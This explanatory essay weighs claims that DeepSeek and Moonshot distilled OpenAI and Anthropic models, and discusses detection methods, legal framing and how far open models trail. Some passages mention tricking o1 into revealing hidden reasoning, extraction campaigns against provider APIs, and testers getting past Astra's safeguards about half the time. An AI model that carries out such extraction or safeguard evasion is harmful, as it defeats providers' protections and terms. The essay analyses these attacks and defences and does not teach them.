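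Commentators again went further than the text. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, says OpenAI and Microsoft claimed in 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. OpenAI had said at the time that it was reviewing indications of this. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, said that DeepSeek's makers had "ripped off OpenAI". DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

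### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to train their latest models. The DeepSeek model was V4.1-Flash 1017, an upgrade released on 17 October, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models*. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

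Unlike the memo, this report concerns training itself. It cites people with direct knowledge, and its value as evidence depends on where they work. Someone at DeepSeek could know what went into the model, while someone at OpenAI could know what DeepSeek's accounts had requested but would have to guess the rest. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim. It also relays an explanation from people cited in the reporting that the Chinese companies turned to OpenAI because Anthropic had stricter defences and OpenAI's API was easier to exploit.

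If DeepSeek did query Astra, it could plausibly have obtained real reasoning traces in 2026 as well as answers. Attackers in OpenAI's own tests got past Astra's original safeguards about half the time, and a determined company might have done the same. But IBTimes UK notes that the reporting doesn't establish which extraction techniques the alleged campaigns used, so DeepSeek could equally have trained on ordinary replies.

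OpenAI repeated its accusation in its 20 November post, this time in connection with hidden reasoning. OKdiario reports that OpenAI attributed some of the extraction attempts to DeepSeek and others to people linked to Moonshot. However, an attempt may fail, and a company may not use the text it extracts.

### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek has said little in public about the accusations. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* that the company did not immediately respond to CNN in April 2026. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded instead, crediting China's progress to its "own dedication and effort" and to international cooperation. Tom's Hardware reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) that Beijing rejected the claims again in September and threatened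 "countermeasures" if the United States used them to hold back Chinese AI.

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer earlier, when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025. According to Gibney's news article on the paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model, V3-Base, had learned from the web and would have taken in any AI-generated text already there.

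In the supplementary material to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek reports that V3-Base's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic text from OpenAI in the final phase of pretraining.

Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Gibney that he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not learned from OpenAI's examples. But other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method, and their results suggested that it worked well enough without those examples. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Gibney that DeepSeek's reply was about as convincing as any publication could be. Tunstall could judge from the paper and DeepSeek's answers whether its account was plausible, but he couldn't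 audit it because referees don't see the training data.

DeepSeek's denial is also narrower than the accusation. It covers only copied reasoning examples and the deliberate use of OpenAI's text in the last part of pretraining. Both denials could be true even if DeepSeek used OpenAI's models to grade answers or clean data, as OpenAI told the committee DeepSeek did. The denial also leaves out most of the fine-tuning that turned V3-Base into the V3 chatbot, which came after pretraining and consisted mostly of ordinary requests and replies rather than reasoning examples.

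The paper's description of the cold start, in which DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on thousands of example traces, changed between versions. The January 2025 version lists several ways of collecting the traces, including prompting unnamed models to write detailed answers with reflection and checking. The *Nature* version describes using R1-Zero's correct traces after people and a language model rewrote them. Mahmood tells the committee that DeepSeek "described how it used external data" and probably collected a few thousand samples through a few accounts. He cites the paper for this, and the number matches the cold start, but the paper does not attribute the examples to OpenAI.

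### Which outputs could have helped R1

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces the whole time DeepSeek was training R1. To get more than summaries, answers and the few published examples, DeepSeek would have had to trick o1 into revealing its reasoning or ask it to write an explanation afterwards, as Huang and colleagues did with o1-mini. Tricking o1 is perhaps what OpenAI meant by extracting "reasoning outputs". GPT-4 and GPT-4o had no hidden traces, and their worked solutions were fully visible.

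How much any of this text could have contributed depends on where in the training DeepSeek used it.

| Stage of training | What OpenAI's models could have supplied | Probable benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of V3-Base | Answers and worked solutions, from the web or collected on purpose | A better-prepared base model |
| R1-Zero's reinforcement learning | New problems, or tests for coding tasks | Small, because simple programs gave the rewards |
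| Cold start | A few thousand traces, or help with rewriting them | More readable traces and an easier start |
| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | Grades for filtering, and ordinary replies | Cleaner data and better everyday answers |
| Final reinforcement learning | Judgements of which reply is more helpful | A more helpful style |

A small number of stolen traces would have been most useful in the cold start, but the cold start can't account for most of R1's ability in mathematics. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with no example traces, while the base model scored 59.0% after training on the cold-start examples alone. Even if all of these examples had come from o1, DeepSeek would have had a better mathematical reasoner, R1-Zero, before it used them.

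This argument assumes that DeepSeek described R1-Zero accurately and that its base model had not already learned long reasoning from o1. DeepSeek says V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. Its reinforcement learning also improved Qwen2-Math-7B, a model too old to have been trained on o1's output. Neither fact rules out that V3-Base benefited from GPT-4's worked solutions, which had been on the web for more than a year, but they make it hard to explain R1-Zero as a copy of o1.

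Copied replies could have had more effect outside mathematics. R1's fine-tuning data included about 200,000 examples that didn't concern reasoning, for which DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data. Any replies from OpenAI's models in V3's data could have reached R1 this way. They would have affected R1's manner and perhaps its usefulness in conversation, which the reasoning benchmarks barely measure.

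The US government's list of models that DeepSeek allegedly copied offers little support for the idea that o1 was the source. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists twelve models from which DeepSeek allegedly took data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. None is from the o1 family. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before R1's release, along with "GPT-4 Mini" if the agencies mean GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.7 came out a month after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies give.

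The later entries may refer to updated versions, since DeepSeek released a new R1 in May 2025 and revised V3 several times, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still don't fit the dates. The agencies list legal work, creative writing, question answering and drafting with a chain of thought among the skills DeepSeek took. These are closer to a general assistant's skills than to o1's competition mathematics. The agencies may well have intelligence they can't publish, but the document doesn't show that the original R1 learned its reasoning from an American model.

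If OpenAI's allegation is true, it is evidence that a rival can use a closed model's replies and grades to improve its own training. It would not show that DeepSeek obtained o1's reasoning ability from the traces alone, because DeepSeek also had a working reinforcement learning method, which others have since used.

### Why resemblance is weak evidence

V3 often identifies itself as ChatGPT. Mahmood cites this as public evidence about the model's training data and takes it as a sign of how extensively DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models.

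But a language model has no special access to facts about its own origin. When a user asks what it is, it answers with whatever text its training made probable. By 2024 the web held many conversations in which an AI answered that question by saying it was ChatGPT, and a model trained on those pages could give the same answer unless its developer trained it to give another. Google's Gemini, when asked in Mandarin, had called itself the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu, as the TechCrunch article that Mahmood cites mentions, but few people concluded that Google had distilled Baidu's model.

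A model calling itself ChatGPT is evidence that it was distilled from OpenAI's models only to the extent that distilled models do this more often than models trained just on web text. Suppose that 60% of distilled models call themselves ChatGPT, and 40% of web-trained models do (both figures are invented). Seeing a model do so then multiplies the odds that it was distilled by 60/40, or 1.5. Someone who had thought distillation as likely as not should move from 50% to 60%. The evidence would be stronger if the figure for web-trained models were close to zero, but it probably isn't, because text from OpenAI's models is so common online.

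Tests of writing style share this difficulty and have others. In March 2025 Copyleaks, a company that detects machine-written text, reported that its classifiers had attributed 74.2% of R1's texts to OpenAI. Copyleaks had trained the classifiers on texts from the Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI model families. The classifiers could also return no match, as they did for 99.3% of texts from Microsoft's Phi-4. Copyleaks took this as confirmation that Microsoft had trained Phi-4 independently.

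Phi-4 is a poor control because Microsoft says it trained the model on large amounts of synthetic text, much of it from GPT-4o. The test still found no resemblance between Phi-4's style and that of OpenAI's models. It found a strong resemblance for DeepSeek's model, although DeepSeek denies using OpenAI's output. Style is evidently an unreliable guide to the source of a model's training data. Developers can rewrite copied text before they train on it, and reinforcement learning can change a model's style further.

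When DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, the developer Sam Paech noticed that its wording had shifted, and suggested that DeepSeek had switched from training on OpenAI's synthetic text to Gemini's. A change in style between versions is somewhat better evidence of distillation than a resemblance at one moment, because the web as a whole would not have changed so fast. But DeepSeek could have altered its data in many other ways, and Gemini's text was also spreading online.

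### What would settle the matter

An independent auditor with access to both companies' records could determine fairly quickly whether DeepSeek copied OpenAI's replies. The auditor could use a program to search DeepSeek's training sets for long passages from the replies OpenAI sent to the suspect accounts. A match would be hard to explain innocently if the reply had never appeared on the web. Neither company has much reason to agree to an audit, since OpenAI would have to expose customer records and DeepSeek would have to expose its secret training data.

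OpenAI could do part of the work alone, because R1 and V3 are open-weight models. It can calculate a DeepSeek model's average next-token loss on any reply, which is usually lower for text the model has trained on. OpenAI would compare the loss on replies it sent to the suspect accounts with the loss on new, unreleased replies from the same OpenAI model to the same questions. If the loss was consistently lower on the replies sent to those accounts, DeepSeek probably trained on them.

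The comparison controls for style, because both groups come from the same teacher. It works best when a developer has trained on each example several times, as in fine-tuning, and much less well for text that appeared once among trillions of tokens. A rival can avoid detection by rewriting the replies. The comparison also would not detect a rival's use of the teacher for grading, since a grade leaves no text to recognise.

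A provider can prepare a stronger test by planting markers. The three US agencies recommend that companies subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. The same alterations could identify whoever trains on them. Suppose a provider picks 20 questions that each have ten equally good answers, such as which of ten names to give a character, and always sends the suspect accounts the same choice for each question. If a rival's later model makes the planted choice on at least 12 of the 20, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 17 million. The provider would need to keep those replies off the public web and record its choices before the rival released its model. Markers can't help with R1, which DeepSeek had finished before any of this became public.

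Even proof of copying would not show how much the copying helped. Measuring that would require training the same model without OpenAI's text, which only DeepSeek could do.

### Contract, theft and the charge of inconsistency

OpenAI's supporters often describe the alleged distillation as theft, but Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each judged that the Chinese companies broke their terms of service, which is "a contractual violation". IBTimes UK likewise notes that the Astra allegations mainly concern possible breaches of a service agreement and that no court has established them. OpenAI's terms give customers ownership of the output, so the company would have a weak claim to own the text itself. The contract claim may not apply to someone who used the models through a reseller.

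The practice is also common outside China. According to LawAI, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, calls training on closed APIs a longstanding grey area and discloses that the institute's own Olmo models learned from both open and closed models. These examples don't excuse fraudulent accounts, if DeepSeek used them, but they suggest that OpenAI objects partly to who is copying and on what scale.

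A more awkward reply concerns OpenAI's own training data. When OpenAI first complained in January 2025, the news site 404 Media ran the headline "OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us". The newsletter post *distilling the arguments down* likens OpenAI's complaint to that of authors and publishers, who object that AI companies used their work without permission to build products that compete with them. According to the post, the backlash was bad enough that the American companies stopped complaining in public for a while.

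OpenAI answers the authors that training on copyrighted work is fair use, the American rule that permits some uses without the owner's consent. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reports that the company asked the White House in March 2025 to protect its freedom to train on such work. OpenAI argued that its models learn patterns from existing works and make something new, without eroding the commercial value of the originals. On that view, DeepSeek's case differs from OpenAI's because a distilled model does the same job as its teacher and takes its customers, and because DeepSeek's staff allegedly evaded a restriction they knew about.

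The second difference is more persuasive. Many writers would say that a chatbot does compete with them, and some publishers had also forbidden the collection of their pages. OpenAI can hold both positions in law, since fair use is a defence to a copyright claim and doesn't release a customer from a contract. It is harder to justify, in principle, describing training on other people's writing as learning and distillation as free-riding.

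## How far open models trail, and the other ways methods spread

Outsiders can't inspect DeepSeek's training data, but they can measure how long the best closed models stay ahead of the best open-weight ones. If keeping reasoning traces and methods secret protected a lead, the lead should last. The estimates below put the lead at three to ten months. Those for general ability come from Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Those for hacking skill come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), and from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

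| Skill | Open-weight models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, April and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
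| Hacking | Zhipu's GLM-5.3, estimate of October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

### How to calculate a lag

Epoch's general estimates use its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day of the 2026 period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The time since that date is the daily lag, and the published figure is the average of these daily lags. The daily lag grows by one day each day until a better open model appears.

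The test for "significantly better" is lenient. Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, has 153.5, but both scores are uncertain enough that the test could treat the models as level. When Epoch instead required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

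The average gap was 8 points, compared with 7 in Epoch AI's earlier estimate. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, also differ by roughly 8 points. So the same gap can look like four months or eight, depending on how one converts points into time.

AISI instead looked for the older closed model that performed most like each open one. It gave every model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because AISI had fewer tests of that kind.

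A lag measured on the day an open model comes out tends to be shorter because it excludes the wait for the next open model. yaroslavvb (2026) used this method in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and put GLM-5.2 only 3.4 months behind, level with GPT-5.4 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

Most of these figures probably understate the lag, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. It also notes that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies, which may serve a degraded version of an open model. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks used questions that developers could not have trained on, which may partly explain its longer estimate.

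The lag also varies by task. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

### From o1-preview to the first open equivalents

OpenAI released o1-preview, with its traces hidden, on 12 September 2024. Judged on AIME 2024 alone, open-weight models caught up in less than four months, when Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview scored slightly higher than o1-preview. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just over four months after o1-preview. R1 scored far higher than o1-preview on AIME and 2 points lower on GPQA Diamond.

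On broader tests, open models took longer to catch up. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, but finds that R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, a private benchmark. For *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran a set of reasoning benchmarks themselves and combined the results on a scale where the period's best model scores 100. Open models started 12 points behind and closed that gap with the updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

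Open models took longer to catch up before reasoning models. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no open model matched it until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, more than a year later. GPT-4 had no hidden traces, so rivals could read everything it wrote. Providers' leads haven't grown since they began hiding traces, but this doesn't show that hiding them is useless, because investment in open models grew enormously in the meantime.

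Cloutier and colleagues claim that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones has halved with each generation. For the current generation of agents, they give 4.8 months for an open model to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to pass GPT-5.2. Only the first figure is close to half of the previous generation's 8.5 months, so the pattern depends on which closed model is used for the comparison.

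### Four routes that need no distillation

We would expect a short lag if rivals were distilling the leading models, but also if they were learning the methods in other ways, several of which are documented.

Publication is the most obvious of the other ways methods spread. DeepSeek described R1's training in January 2025, so any developer that caught up after that could have used the published method instead of OpenAI's traces.

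Publication can't explain R1 itself or Moonshot's Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that appeared within days of it. Moonshot could not have read DeepSeek's paper and trained a model in that time, so the two companies must have been working in parallel. This is good evidence that more than one team could work out how to train such a model, but weaker evidence that they did so without OpenAI's help. Both had known since September 2024 that large-scale reinforcement learning worked, and either could have trained on text from OpenAI's models.

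Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others commit resources to it, and compares this to the four-minute mile. The essay repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had probably done most of the work already.

A better-documented case from biology suggests that a competent team can nearly reproduce a system from a rough public description. Within seven months, a small academic team came close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's architecture but not the details or the training innovations, which DeepMind published on 15 July 2021, the same day the team published its own program. By Epoch AI's reading of the published charts, the team's program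 scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

Open research had also explored similar ideas before o1 existed. By mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute, the computation a model uses while working on an answer. OpenAI had earlier published a paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps. A company that had read this research mainly needed to learn from o1 that the approach worked at scale.

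People who change jobs can take with them unpublished details that no reasoning trace contains, such as failed experiments. By June 2023 a group of researchers had left Meta's AI laboratory for Mistral, a French start-up, and that December Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, then one of the strongest open models. It is hard to tell how much unpublished knowledge they took with them, since Meta published much of its work. Epoch also mentions moves from OpenAI to Mistral, without dates. No public case links a named employee's move to a rival's progress in training reasoning models, though knowledge passed on this way would leave little public evidence.

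Staff movement probably helps the leading American companies at least as much as their rivals. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

These explanations are hard to tell apart by the length of the lag. Epoch supposes that a new training run takes about three months, even for a company that learns the method on the day of release. With a four-month lag, such a company would have one month for everything else. Distillation could explain that speed, but so could the company having started its own research earlier, as Moonshot evidently had.

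### What happened when Anthropic tightened its defences

If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, they will probably slow down or switch to other teacher models when a provider makes its models harder to copy. The closest thing to a test of this came in autumn 2026.

DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly switched from distilling Claude to distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to IBTimes UK, Anthropic says the number of reasoning tokens extracted from its platform fell by a factor of 10 to 100 after it introduced new classifiers, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting.

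But the two companies had another reason to switch. Astra was new, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* calls it the most powerful model OpenAI had released. MiniMax had earlier switched quickly to a new Claude model, though no change in Anthropic's defences had forced it to.

The dates don't establish the cause either. Anthropic announced its results on 12 October, and DeepSeek released the model that allegedly learned from Astra on 17 October. DeepSeek could not have collected the data, trained on it and released the model in five days, so if it turned to Astra at all, it did so before the announcement. To establish the cause, one would need to know when the new defences took effect and when each company's traffic moved. Anthropic and OpenAI hold those records between them.

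Evidence of a slowdown is weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, suggests that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, up from Mozilla's September estimate of three to six, but gives no method for the higher figure. It reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 18 points. In June the gap between the best open and closed models on that index was 9 points.

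Some of that increase comes from tests added to the index, on which Chinese models do worse. The United States also tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips. A slowdown in late 2026 could therefore come from the loss of chips, the loss of a teacher model, or faster progress by the American companies.

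The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* proposes a different comparison, between skills customers can get from Claude and skills they can't. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so training data collected from Claude would contain little of it. A model distilled from Claude should then be strong at ordinary programming and weak at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws.

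In a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The best American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, scored 76%. They gained full control of the target on an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did.

But an ordinary lag would produce the same result. AISI saw a large jump in hacking ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 came out in July, so if it was four to seven months behind, it would resemble the closed models of December to March, before the jump. Moonshot may also have put less effort into exploits than into the coding that its customers pay for. The Decoder's explanation would be more convincing if Chinese models consistently lagged further in blocked subjects than in equally new and difficult subjects that the classifiers allow.

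### Withholding a trace and withholding a model

Even if a provider hides a model's reasoning traces, rivals can train on the other output it sells, but outsiders have nothing to train on if the provider doesn't release the model.

Anthropic's Mythos shows how delaying a release can protect a model from distillation. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. AISI was testing Mythos Preview by April, but a rival without early access could have collected no Mythos output during those 114 days, however many accounts it controlled. That protection apparently ended soon after Fable 5 went on sale, even though its raw reasoning was hidden. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of training Kimi on Fable's best outputs. He published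 no evidence that outsiders could check. The two releases were at most six and a half weeks apart, which is enough time for a late round of fine-tuning but hardly enough to train a large model from scratch.

Such delays also distort the measured lag, which starts from a closed model's release. If an open model matched Fable 5 six months after Fable 5's release, it would be nearly ten months behind the assumed end of Mythos's training. Such delays aren't new. OpenAI waited 218 days after finishing GPT-4's training to release it.

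A company that withholds a model earns little or nothing from it but still has to pay for its training. It can use the model for its own research, which Epoch expects to matter more as models improve. It can also sell the model only to selected customers or block certain requests, but the protection then depends on how well it controls those customers and requests. None of this stops an employee from leaving or a rival from working out the method independently.

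### How much progress comes from distillation

Nobody has published a credible percentage for distillation's contribution. Epoch AI has made the most careful estimate, in terms of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu together. Epoch "weakly" guesses that distillation lets a company reach a given level of broad ability with several times less computing, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. If the saving were fourfold (an invented figure), a company with a tenth of a rival's computing power would compete as if it had 40%.

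The guess rests on a few loosely comparable cases. Distilling R1 into Qwen models reduced the pretraining computation needed for the same score severalfold on GPQA Diamond, but a hundredfold or more on MATH. Epoch finds such a large difference between the benchmarks suspicious, and Qwen appears to have memorised MATH500 problems, which is one reason to trust the GPQA Diamond figure more. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

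CNAS argues that distillation has a larger effect than any one company's queries suggest. Distillation gives the student model a better start in its own reinforcement learning, which can lead to further gains. Other Chinese developers can then distil the resulting open-weight model without querying an American one. Both mechanisms are plausible, but CNAS doesn't measure either.

Epoch reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to do so if the outputs of American models supplied most of what they needed. Epoch also cites Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute, who thinks the data taken from Claude could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training. But he thinks strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning.

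In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman recommend US sanctions to punish distillation, but they call the magnitude of the transfer "unclear and disputed". They note that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a company's existing training and don't always improve the result, and that Chinese companies make advances of their own. This concession carries some weight because it weakens their case for sanctions.

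These estimates are more consistent with each other than the rhetoric around them is. Distillation probably helps a well-staffed company catch up faster, especially in narrow skills that a teacher model's outputs fully show. It is much less likely to explain how such a company became competitive, since DeepSeek and Moonshot had their own base models and working reinforcement learning before most of the alleged campaigns. Epoch thinks that, of its three routes, only original research gives a company with less computing power a chance of overtaking the leaders. The other two, copying methods and distilling models, mainly help it keep up.
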